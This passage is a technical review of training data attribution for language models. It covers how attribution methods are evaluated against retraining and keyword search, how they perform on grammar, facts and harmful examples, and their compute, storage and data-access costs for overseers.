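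The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that more than 84% of the contribution to each token comes from concepts. This figure combines known and discovered concepts, so an overseer can't tell from it how much of a prediction comes from concepts named before training. Madsen and colleagues report that the model's average test results are within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

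The company also tested whether the concept names make sense to people. In a study reported in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, annotators reviewed the characteristic words of 100 concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, other annotators rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. The pipeline's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50. The names therefore describe the word lists reasonably well, but these ratings don't measure whether the corresponding vectors in the model mean the same thing.

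Guide Labs' release post for Steerling-8B says the model's training data attribution can trace an output to the training data that "drove the output". The technical report is much more careful and calls the method a proxy for influence, not a causal account. The model converts a passage of its output into a vector and retrieves the most similar of about 11 billion chunks of training text. A different model produced the vectors for these chunks, so a small network first has to translate between the two models' vectors.

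That translation weakens even the modest claim that the retrieved texts are similar in Steerling-8B's own representation. According to the June version of the report, the similarity has to reflect that representation, and using the same encoder for retrieval and prediction guarantees that it does. The actual system uses two encoders, so its results are at best activating examples, chosen partly by another model's measure of similarity. PRISM at least retrieves texts using the same prototypes that make up its predictions.

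Steerling-8B's concepts have had one outside test. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the model descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those who needed urgent attention. On the cases written by a physician, it missed 85 of 132 hazards. The researchers then changed the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. The best setting corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Changing random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, so the chosen concepts did no better than random ones. The best setting switched the hazard concepts off, which should have made the model miss more hazards if those concepts had represented danger in the expected way.

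A simple steering vector worked better on an ordinary model, correcting 19 of 79 misses and breaking 4 of 65 correct answers. Basu and colleagues overwrote Steerling-8B's concept activations directly, whereas Madsen and colleagues add a concept's vector to several layers and adjust the strength for each concept, so a gentler intervention might have worked better. The result is still a warning for prototypes, because changing a unit may not produce the correction a person wanted, even if the unit has a sensible name and an exact contribution to every prediction.

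## Whether the top-ranked documents are the ones that taught the model

An attribution method returns a ranking even if its scores are mostly noise, so researchers have to check whether the model learned from the top-ranked documents. They check this in four ways, and a method can do well on one and poorly on another.

### How researchers measure accuracy

Leave-one-out retraining follows the definition of influence most closely, but in a large model the random differences between training runs hide the effect of a single document. Ley and colleagues also argue that retraining is not the only ground truth if the aim is to explain one particular model. They have a point, since retraining produces a different model.

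Researchers can test many documents at once by predicting the results of retraining on random subsets. They train up to several hundred models, each on a random part of the data, and add up the scores of the documents in each part. If the scores are accurate, models with higher totals should show more of the behaviour. Suppose that documents A, B, C and D have scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1, where a positive score means that a document makes an answer more likely:

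| Training subset | Sum of scores | Log-probability of the answer after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | −2.0 |
| A and C | 3 | −2.9 |
| B and D | 0 | −2.2 |
| C and D | −1 | −3.1 |

"A and C" ranks above "B and D" by score but below it by retraining. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.8, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran this check on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in *Bergson*, their paper on an open-source library of attribution methods. They fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times. Averaged over 50 queries, the correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. The setup suits MAGIC, which differentiates through one specific training run. Still, EK-FAC and TrackStar, the methods researchers have used on large pretraining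 corpora, predicted little of the effect of retraining here. Random subsets also rarely leave out most of the documents that teach one thing, so even a high correlation doesn't guarantee that a method can predict the effect of removing a whole cluster of them.

Another approach checks whether a method recovers data known to carry a property. A researcher might add documents that state an invented fact and count how many of them reach the top of the ranking. This takes few resources and gives a percentage, but it treats every other document as a mistake, including any that helped the model in a less obvious way.

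The retraining test, also called filter-and-retrain, involves removing the top-ranked documents as a group, retraining the model and measuring whether the behaviour weakens. This test is the closest to what an overseer would do with the ranking. The result should be compared with controls, such as removing random documents or documents found by keyword search. If the behaviour doesn't weaken, either the ranking was wrong or the remaining documents teach the same thing.

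Quirke and colleagues ran such a test on individual tokens. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text that included biosecurity material and used MAGIC to score how much each token helped the model on a biosecurity exam. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the exam loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. The ranking therefore identified tokens that mattered more than random ones, but the researchers did not compare it with a keyword search.

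Most of these checks use facts or exam questions, because an open-ended answer has no known source. Such an answer can mix facts, style and structure from many texts, as *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) points out. The paper therefore uses the tail-patch score, a low-compute proxy that measures whether a little more training on the top documents makes the answer more likely. The paper checked this proxy by retraining from scratch, but only for four test samples.

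### Removing a property and looking for it

Sindlinger and colleagues combined recovery with retraining. Earlier tests assumed that a model had learned a property from the documents that display it, whereas they checked this first:

1. They chose a property and used a filter to divide the corpus into sentences that have it and sentences that don't.
2. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences without the property.
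3. They gave both models sets of alternatives, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They kept the cases in which the full model preferred the right version and the filtered model did not.
4. For these cases, they computed influence scores and counted how many of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property.

The ranking used the difference between a sentence's influence on the right version and its influence on the wrong one. Since the two versions differ only in the property, taking the difference should cancel the influence of everything they share.

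The researchers tested the four grammatical properties on models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. For facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", they also trained a model on Wikipedia. They compared three attribution methods (gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC) with a BM25 keyword search. Precision is the share of the top ten sentences that had the property, and the table shows the highest precision among the three attribution methods.

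| Property | Right and wrong version | Best precision | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | up to 51% | about equal |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
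| Facts, openly licensed text | Right and wrong capital, birthplace etc. | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Right and wrong capital, birthplace etc. | 26% | lower |

K-FAC was best on all four grammatical properties and TrackStar was best on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

BM25's perfect score on reflexives is less impressive than it looks, because the two versions differ only in a word like "himself" and a keyword search on the difference finds sentences with that word. The same procedure hurts BM25 on facts, because the difference between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" is only the name of a country. When the researchers searched with the correct sentence alone, BM25 did substantially better on facts.

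An overseer often has a harmful answer but no matching harmless one. Ranking documents by the right version alone gave fairly similar results to using both the right and wrong versions for "there", questions and facts, but it was not enough for reflexives and words that need a negation. The overseer could write a harmless version of the answer for comparison, much as researchers contrast two sets of prompts to find a concept vector.

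The check in step 3 worked better for some properties than for others. Filtering cut the largest model's accuracy on words that need a negation from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On questions, however, even the full model was right only 59% of the time. The researchers also trained the two models on their data in different orders, so some of the cases they kept were probably due to luck rather than the missing sentences. Filtering out the sentences about a fact cut accuracy on facts with support in Wikipedia only slightly, from 20.5% to 17.3%. This left 261 facts that only the full model got right. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model with only one random seed.

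### Is indirect evidence a mistake?

Most of the top-ranked sentences that lacked a grammatical property were still related to it. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but "his" refers back to the boy as a reflexive would, so the sentence could plausibly help a model choose "himself".

Facts are harder to judge. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the sentences named both entities, such as Paris and France, and 66% named only one. About 22% were fragments without a complete verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", but most of these named a correct entity, so they overlap with the other groups. A few stated the same relation for another country or contained "capital of" without either entity.

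Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that the fragments rank highly because they scaled all gradients to unit length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text. If so, the fragments' high ranking is an error of the method. Sentences with one entity, however, may be real evidence. Training on many texts that mention "Paris" makes a model assign it a higher probability as an answer, and that can be enough for the model to pick it from a list of candidates.

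The filtering experiment can't rule this out. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, the filter also removed sentences that named only that entity, but only sentences that named both entities counted as hits. Some of the sentences counted as misses may therefore be among those whose removal made the model lose the fact.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues tested indirect evidence by retraining models in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). They trained five small models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and computed influence scores for 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside every sentence that displays it, took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and trained again without them. Each retrained model had the same initial parameters and data order as the original.

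Removing the top-ranked sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, for every phenomenon and every model. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that best matched the test sentences by BM25 also lowered accuracy less. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for removing another phenomenon's. The researchers computed the scores and measured the damage on separate test sentences, so the scores weren't merely fitted to the test.

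This is strong evidence that models learn grammar from sentences that don't display it, and that influence scores can find such sentences. Indirect evidence mattered more than direct evidence in the five phenomena where the researchers could compare them. But the comparison is uneven, because it sets the most influential indirect sentences against a random sample of direct ones, and many direct ones were left in the corpus.

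The result is evidence about a group of 60,000 sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and not about any particular ten, so a list of ten could contain several errors even if the group as a whole is right. Dai and colleagues also found the largest drops in accuracy for phenomena that the models had barely learned. On one type of question, the original accuracy was 31%, which is worse than guessing.

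A low recovery rate therefore doesn't prove that a ranking is wrong, because the top-ranked documents may be indirect evidence for the fact. But that explanation could be given for any ranking, and an overseer can test it only by retraining the model without those documents.

### Why keyword search kept winning

Attribution methods have performed poorly on facts since the first systematic test, in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022). Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on sentences stating facts it had not yet learned, then tested which method could find those sentences. BM25, a keyword search method that doesn't use the model, beat both gradient methods and comparisons of the model's activations.

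Akyürek and colleagues gave two reasons why this comparison might put attribution methods at a disadvantage. The model might already have partly learned some of the facts, in which case it learned little from the new sentences and they shouldn't rank highly. The sentences also shared many words with the test questions, which helps a keyword search. On a second data set with invented entities and more varied wording, attribution methods were much more competitive.

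The problem persisted at larger scale. Sindlinger and colleagues report that when *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* searched a corpus of more than 160 billion tokens with TrackStar, BM25 was still better at finding passages that state the fact. They also cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues, in which EK-FAC placed documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. For reasoning questions, Ruis and colleagues found that influential documents tended to show how to solve a type of problem and seldom contained the answer. This procedural knowledge, as they call it, is another form of indirect evidence, and a keyword search for the answer would miss it.

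However, some of the failures on facts are plain errors. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* fine-tuned a model on invented functions that always return the same value. Since the functions existed nowhere else, the researchers knew exactly which documents had taught the model each one. TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents when each function had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50 differently worded documents. EK-FAC's recall fell from 70% to 45% between the same two cases. Concepts such as harmful advice are closer to the second case, because many documents teach them in different words.

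The paper traces part of the problem to the training loss. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the usual loss is −log p. An alternative, the negative log-odds, is −log[p/(1 − p)]. Differentiating both with respect to p gives −1/p and −1/[p(1 − p)], so

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds.

A token that the finished model predicts with 99% probability keeps only 1% of its log-odds gradient, while a token predicted with 50% probability keeps half. But the well-predicted tokens may be the ones that state the fact, and the model may predict them well because it learned the fact from them.

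In one setting, switching to the log-odds loss and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the recall of simple gradient similarity from 1% to 100%. These changes also helped in a retraining test on the real facts from Akyürek and colleagues. Retraining without the top documents lowered accuracy by 40% instead of 8% with TRAK, and by 46% instead of 30% with EK-FAC.

This correction departs from the derivation of influence functions, because the developer did not train the model on the log-odds loss. It probably helps because the standard score estimates how giving a document slightly more weight would change the finished model, and that change can be almost zero if the model has already learned what the document teaches. The tests covered only single-token answers, and an overseer would have to choose how many tokens to average without knowing the right documents.

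Benchmarks also differ in how much shared words help a method find the right texts. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced names in the supporting texts with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that matching words no longer identified the sources. Gradient methods then beat BM25. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the best gradient method found 63% of the supporting texts within the top 50, compared with 31% for BM25. But comparing the model's activations, without using gradients, also found 63%. They also report that removing the texts found by attribution and retraining changed the model's factual predictions the most.

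No method was best on every task in the benchmark. For choosing pretraining data, a classifier that rates how educational a text is did as well as or better than gradient similarity, with a tenth of the computation. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should be judged by how well it guides such decisions, but it also concedes that the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. Grounding a concept requires finding the examples that already influenced the model.

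### Harmful examples and their look-alikes

*DATE-LM* also includes a task closer to oversight. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and used other unsafe examples as queries. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means all the hidden examples come first. They then made the task harder by adding harmful requests with safe replies, mostly refusals, to the harmless data.

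| Method | Ordinary harmless data | With safe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, 1-billion-parameter Llama model | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| Activation similarity, 8-billion-parameter Llama model | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The attribution methods ranked many safe replies near the top. These replies are hard to defend as indirect evidence, because training on a refusal should make an unsafe answer less likely. An overseer who deleted the top examples would have removed some of the data that kept the model safe. When the researchers removed the top 30 examples without accounting for this problem, an attribution method still improved the retrained model's safety more than the alternatives did.

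The *DataDignity* benchmark (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) also includes look-alikes. Li and colleagues wrote 3,537 fake encyclopedia articles, trained nine models on them, and added decoys that cover the same topic but leave out the fact in question. The best standard search method put the right article in its top ten 35% of the time. A ranker trained on labelled pairs of answers and articles reached 52%. But such a ranker learns to recognise which text supports an answer, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the model would have answered differently had it not been trained on that text.

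### From single documents to regions of the corpus

Average scores may be useful even if individual scores are unreliable. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) applied TrackStar to OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters and public training data. They judged scores for single documents too noisy to interpret, so they sorted web documents by 24 topics and 24 formats and averaged the scores within each of the 576 resulting regions, such as "social life, question-and-answer forum".

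They sampled up to 10,000 documents per region, about 5.7 million in total. If the errors in the scores were independent, averaging 10,000 scores would shrink the error by a factor of 100, the square root of 10,000. But averaging would not remove errors that affect a whole region in the same way. If a method overrates short texts, for example, every region full of short texts will look more influential than it is.

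In the averages, documentation and other technical text mostly ranked highest for three of the four benchmarks, which cover science reasoning, scientific knowledge and social science knowledge. For SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, literature, social life and conversational formats ranked highest. Its top region was customer-support text about literature, which scored 16 standard deviations above the average region. The same region counted strongly against both knowledge benchmarks. Literature could plausibly teach social understanding, but it is less clear why customer-support text about literature would be the best source.

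To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues made the model unlearn documents, which means training it further so that it gets worse at predicting them while keeping its other abilities. This takes much less compute than pretraining again without the documents, but it may not have the same effect. Within each topic, they compared unlearning the highest-scoring documents with unlearning random ones.

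For SocialIQA, the high-scoring documents clearly mattered more than random ones. There was weak evidence of this for scientific knowledge and none for social-science knowledge. For science reasoning, unlearning the high-scoring documents typically did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. Both groups came from the same topic, so this comparison tests the scores of documents within a topic, which the researchers had considered too noisy. It provides little evidence about whether the map of 576 regions is right. A more direct check would compare unlearning a high-scoring region with unlearning a low-scoring one.

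### Rewriting influential examples

A ranking may also seem wrong because removing documents is a poor way to use it. Luo and colleagues explored this with abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 such refusals and selected the 2.5% at either end. One of the most helpful examples was a refusal to give the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, because she is fictional.

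One experiment first doubled the weight of the selected examples or deleted them, then retrained the model with the data in the same order. By the definition of an influence score, giving helpful examples more weight should make the model abstain more often, and deleting them should make it abstain less. The effects were unstable and sometimes the opposite of those predicted. Other weights did not produce a consistent relationship between weight and behaviour either.

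Next, they kept the question in each selected example and rewrote its answer. Changing the answers to refusals made all four models abstain more often, and changing them to attempts to answer made the models abstain less often. The effects were larger and lasted longer than those of rewriting random examples. Results were similar for refusing unsafe requests, but in some models the effect of rewriting the helpful examples faded during training.

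Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores find examples that can be used to change a behaviour, though not by reweighting them. This helps an overseer who wants to correct a model during fine-tuning. It doesn't show that the original examples taught the model to abstain, since rewriting them replaces what they taught. A question about a fictional person's personal data is a good example for teaching abstention, whatever its original answer was. Reweighting is a better test of the original ranking, and its failure is evidence against that ranking. The remaining 97.5% of the data may have compensated for the change, but in that case the top examples weren't necessary for the behaviour.

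### When removing any single source changes little

Attributing an output to a single document assumes that some document made a difference to it. Zheng Dai and David Gifford at MIT tested this assumption for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Their paper, *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (August 2026), reported that the more images a model had trained on, the less any one of them affected its output.

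Retraining a model once for each image left out would have taken far too much compute, so the researchers built models from which they could remove data after training. Each model is an ensemble that averages the outputs of several smaller diffusion models, called components. Every training image goes to a different combination of components, and the researchers remove an image by switching off all the components that trained on it. With four components and two assigned to each image, there are six combinations. If an image went to components 1 and 2, switching them off still leaves every other image represented in component 3 or 4. With 20 components and ten assigned to each image, there are 184,756 combinations, which would be enough for the largest training set in the study.

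For each generated image, the researchers removed every possible source in turn, kept the starting noise the same, and recorded the largest change in the result. This change shrank steadily as the training sets grew from 256 to 162,770 images. It also shrank with larger training sets when a "source" meant all photographs of one person or all works by one artist. A model trained on 50,000 artworks produced an image whose closest match was a landscape by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's work left the image almost the same. In a model trained on 1,336 artworks, removing the artist of the closest match changed the image considerably.

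Two checks support the result. Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits, nearly all with one image left out, and again found smaller changes with more training data. They also divided the digits into 96 groups, so that removing a group always removed about the same share of the data. The changes still shrank as the data grew, so the effect isn't simply due to one image being a smaller part of a larger set.

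"Unattributable" is a matter of degree, though. In a version with only black and white pixels, where an image can stay exactly the same after a removal, just 14 of 3,731 images were unaffected by every possible removal. Dai and Gifford also extrapolate when they call attribution practically impossible for commercial models, which may train on a billion images. They acknowledge that such models occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly. An earlier preprint, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), concluded that the finding undermines leave-one-out analysis for models trained on large data sets. The published version adds that it doesn't rule out attribution to larger subsets of the data.

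Dai and Gifford did not test language models. They conjecture that the effect arises because a model can learn the same features from many images, so it doesn't need any one of them. They expect the same in other kinds of models because this redundancy is a property of the data. Consistent with this explanation, Grosse and colleagues found that no single passage accounted for a language model's reply.

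Text differs in that a language model learns some things from very few sources. If a fact appears in only one article, the model can't learn it without that article unless it can infer the fact from other texts. But a model can learn what harmful advice looks like from many kinds of text, including forums, novels, news reports and safety warnings. If redundancy is the cause, removing any one document, author or website from the pretraining data would barely affect the model's concept of harmful advice.

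Removing all the data that teaches one thing can still have a large effect, as the filtering by Sindlinger and colleagues showed for grammar. The 96 groups of digits were random, so their results aren't evidence against groups chosen by meaning. Fine-tuning data is also a more promising target than pretraining data, because the set is small and a few thousand examples may be the only cause of a new behaviour.

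## What attribution costs and who can run it

Fine-tuning data is also much cheaper to search than pretraining data, because most of the cost of attribution grows with the number of documents. That cost has four parts:

1. **Curvature.** A method that uses the Hessian has to estimate it from the training data. The developer pays for this once per model.
2. **Gradients.** The developer computes a gradient for every training document. This is a one-off cost if she stores the gradients, and a recurring one if she doesn't.
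3. **Storage.** The disk space for the gradients grows with the number of documents and with the detail kept about each.
4. **Queries.** Every new query needs its own gradient, which a program then compares with those of all the documents.

### Paying once or paying every time

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured these resource requirements on the smallest GPT-2 model, with about 233,000 training passages and a batch of 487 queries. It compared EK-FAC with LoGRA, which stores randomly compressed gradients, and with its own method, also called LoRIF, which compresses the gradients further. The last column gives the rank correlation between the results predicted from the scores and the actual results of retraining on random halves of the data.

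| Method | Preparation, once | Each batch of queries | Disk space | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 7 hours | 20 hours | 2.1 GiB | 0.39 |
| LoGRA, large | 37 minutes | 211 seconds | 575 GiB | 0.31 |
| LoGRA, small | 16 minutes | 16 seconds | 36 GiB | 0.14 |
| LoRIF, large | 6 hours | 287 seconds | 511 GiB | 0.34 |
| LoRIF, small | 18 minutes | 3 seconds | 4 GiB | 0.14 |

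EK-FAC was the most accurate, but it stores only the curvature and recomputes every training gradient for each batch. A hundred batches would take about 83 days with EK-FAC and six and a half hours with the large version of LoGRA, including preparation. The small versions return results within seconds but lose more than half of the accuracy.

For larger models, computing the gradients takes up nearly all of the preparation time. Li and colleagues indexed 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for OLMo-3-7B in about 70 hours on a single GPU, the type of chip used to train these models. Computing the curvature took between two minutes and two hours of that time. For Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, indexing 3.8 million examples took up to 200 hours on two GPUs.

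Computing a document's gradient takes about as much work as training on the document once, so indexing a whole pretraining corpus takes roughly as much compute as another pass of training over it. The OLMo examples had at most 1,024 tokens each, or at most about 2.25 billion in total. At the speed of the OLMo run, a trillion tokens would take at least 30,000 GPU-hours, which is a little over a day on a thousand GPUs. A company that has just trained the model can afford this, but most outside researchers can't.

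A developer can avoid much of the extra work by saving the gradients during training, since training computes them anyway. Quirke and colleagues estimate that their tool for saving gradients slows training by 17%. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) captured gradients from OLMo's own training program without modifying it. But a gradient saved early in training describes the unfinished model at that point, so it is better suited to methods that follow the training run than to influence functions.

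### How much the shortcuts save

Kowal and colleagues timed their four methods on 1,000 training examples. The last column extrapolates those times to a million examples on the same hardware, assuming they scale linearly.

| Method | 1,000 examples | A million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds | 13 days |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 14 days |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds | 39 hours |
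| Vector Filter | 57 seconds | 16 hours |

Targeting a concept vector instead of an answer takes almost no extra compute. Vector Filter is about 20 times faster because it only runs each text through the model, without computing gradients. If the first two timings include fitting the Hessian, which doesn't have to be repeated for every thousand examples, extrapolating from them overstates the total time. Even Vector Filter would take about eight months to process 365 million passages on this hardware, although the work is easy to divide among many machines.

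Ley and colleagues found PRISM 470 times as fast as EK-FAC on the same GPU, mostly because PRISM uses stored records while EK-FAC recomputes everything for each query. Without those records, PRISM was only twice as fast.

Storing records can speed up attribution for an ordinary model too. Li and colleagues found that the large version of LoGRA answered a batch about 340 times faster than EK-FAC. Their experiment and PRISM's used different models, data and hardware, so the ratios aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that most of PRISM's speed comes from storing records rather than from the prototypes. The prototypes may improve accuracy for a given amount of storage. Ley and colleagues found that randomly compressed EK-FAC gradients of the same size retained less of the original ranking than PRISM's records did.

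Shortcuts can also change the ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of making K-FAC practical. Two compress the training gradients, and their scores had correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 with each other. The third, which Grosse and colleagues also used, simplifies the query gradients so that one pass over the data can serve many queries. Its scores had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the others, although it found the right sentences almost as often. The comparison used just 16 pairs of queries for each grammatical property, but it means that two careful teams could apply K-FAC to the same model and show an overseer different documents.

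The full study by Sindlinger and colleagues took 1,730 GPU-hours, including model training and failed runs. They estimate that repeating only the reported experiments would take about 730. Those models were tiny by current standards, so checking attribution by retraining takes far more compute for the models overseers care about.

### What a gradient takes up on disk

Suppose a method compresses each training sequence's gradient to 65,536 numbers and stores each number in two bytes. Each gradient then takes 131 kilobytes, and the gradients for a billion sequences take 131 terabytes. A large company can store that much, but a program has to read all of it for every batch of queries. When Li and colleagues timed LoGRA, reading gradients from disk took up 96% of the measured time.

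PRISM's records are no smaller. Each token has 32 active prototypes, and storing a prototype's number and activation together takes four bytes, so a sequence of 1,024 tokens takes 32 × 4 × 1,024 bytes, again 131 kilobytes. The actual records also have to include the next token and a summary of the model's prediction. PRISM's advantages over recomputing gradients are therefore speed and separate scores for each token.

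Gradients can be compressed further because a layer's gradient is a grid of numbers, which two lists can approximate, one with a number for each row and one with a number for each column. Multiplying a row's number by a column's number gives the approximate value of the cell where they meet. A 32 × 32 grid has 1,024 numbers, while the two lists have 64 in total. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces losses of safety back to training data, uses this format.

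The two lists captured only 31% to 39% of the squared size of a typical compressed gradient in OLMo-3-7B, but the ranking lost less quality than this suggests. Storage for the 2.2 million examples fell from 1,639 to 81 GiB, and a little more training on the top-ranked examples raised the probability of the answer by 0.50 percentage points, compared with 0.55 before. With a finer grid, LoRIF raised it by 0.99 points and still needed less than half of LoGRA's space.

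### The largest corpus so far

TrackStar still appears to hold the record for the largest run of gradient-based attribution. In 2024, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* used it to score all 365 million passages, about 160 billion tokens, that an 8-billion-parameter model had seen in pretraining, for more than 5,000 queries. Storing each passage's gradient as 65,536 numbers took 87 terabytes in total. Using more numbers per passage would probably have improved the results for this model, but the researchers ran into memory limits.

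Later work has mostly scaled up models rather than corpora. Liu and colleagues ran three attribution methods, including a compressed version of EK-FAC, on a 110-billion-parameter model using only four GPUs, but these were speed tests on 512 sequences each. Li and colleagues reached 70 billion parameters with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, but left pretraining data to future work. *STRIDE* (2026) returns to pretraining, with models of up to 1.38 billion parameters trained on 18.2 billion tokens. Some of the methods it compares were too slow to finish at that size, so their running times are extrapolations.

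The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether a method could search a real pretraining corpus. Even TrackStar searched only 160 billion tokens, less than an eighth of the 1.35 trillion used to train Steerling-8B, which is the same size as the model TrackStar was run on.

### "These are the documents"

Because of these costs, most studies score only a sample. Suppose a researcher scores a random 1% of a corpus and shows an overseer the top ten documents. On average, the tenth would rank about 1,000th in the whole corpus, and the sample would have only about a one in ten chance of containing any of the true top ten. The researcher can say that these are the most influential documents among those she scored, but not that they are the documents that taught the model the behaviour.

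The effect of sampling depends on how many documents contain the same information. If 100,000 documents contributed to a model's concept of harmful advice, a 1% sample contains about a thousand of them, and the top-ranked documents should still show what kind of text was responsible. Sampling also has little effect on averages over regions of a corpus, such as those by Matlin and colleagues. But if the model learned a dangerous procedure from only ten documents, a 1% sample has a 90% chance of missing all ten. The method will still return a ranked list, with no sign that the source is missing.

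Sampling can also make a method look better than it is, because the correct documents are ranked against fewer others. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* tested TRAK on finding sentences that state a given fact. The score was 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, averaged over all facts, so a perfect method scores 1. With 300 wrong candidates per fact, TRAK scored 0.401. When it had to search all 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001. The full search was possible, since TrackStar scored 0.365 on it.

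Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of five million sentences. For grammar, they kept the share of sentences with each property the same as in the full corpus. For facts, they used a fixed sample of other text and added every sentence about the fact in question. These sentences were therefore more common in the sample than in the training corpus, so a search of the full corpus could well do even worse on facts.

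Filtering the corpus by keywords also saves computation, but its side effect is worse because it removes documents that share no words with the query, including much of the indirect evidence. Truncating long documents also leaves out text. Li and colleagues used only the first 1,024 tokens of each OLMo example and the first 512 of each Apertus example, so their scores can't reflect anything that came later.

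### Looking up exact matches

OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, avoids sampling by solving an easier problem. It finds long passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. It searches the complete training data of the institute's OLMo models, several trillion tokens, and usually responds within seconds.

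The search is fast because it uses an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To find a phrase, a program checks whether it comes before or after the middle of the list, then repeats this with the remaining half. Searching four trillion positions takes about 42 steps. The tool then prioritises long matches made of rare words, since matches on common phrases like "on the other hand" aren't useful. None of this requires gradients or the model's weights (its learned parameters).

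An exact match doesn't prove that the model learned a sentence from that document, especially if the sentence is common, and the tool's developers warn users about this. The tool also misses documents that taught the model the same idea in other words. When a long, unusual passage has a single source, copying is by far the most likely explanation. For a concept like "harmful advice", which many texts express in different ways, exact matches provide little evidence of where the model learned it.

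If the lookup finds nothing, an overseer knows that the phrase isn't in the indexed data, which influence scores from a sample can't show.

### Who has the weights and the data

To run any attribution method, including a simple keyword search, an outsider needs the training data as well as computing power. Methods that use gradients or activations also require the model's weights, so even Vector Filter can't be run through an interface that only returns text. SOURCE and MAGIC also need copies of the model saved during training.

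| What the developer releases | Examples | What an outsider can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | OLMo, Apertus | Behaviour from pretraining or fine-tuning, as far as computing power allows |
| Weights only | Llama, Qwen | The effects of the outsider's own fine-tuning data |
| Access to answers only | Most leading commercial models | Nothing with these methods |

The second row covers many of the models that researchers study, and without the training data they may have to guess what it contained. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) includes a test on Llama3-8B-Instruct, whose training data is not public. The researchers assumed that its pretraining had included OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and scored about 100,000 sequences from it. They then checked whether training the model a little more on the top-ranked sequences made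 its answer more likely.

This is a reasonable way to compare two scoring methods, but it can't show where Llama learned anything. The formula estimates how more weight on a text would change the model, so it can score text the model has never seen. The check has the same limitation, because new text can change a model just as well as text it was trained on. An overseer who searches a substitute corpus may therefore get a convincing list of documents that had no part in training.

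Fully open models remove this problem. Matlin and colleagues could map OLMo 3's pretraining data because it is public, and Li and colleagues used the released weights and fine-tuning sets of OLMo and Apertus without training either model themselves. Researchers can also rerun parts of the training to check a ranking. But findings about OLMo show only what attribution can do in principle, not which documents shaped a closed model trained on different data.

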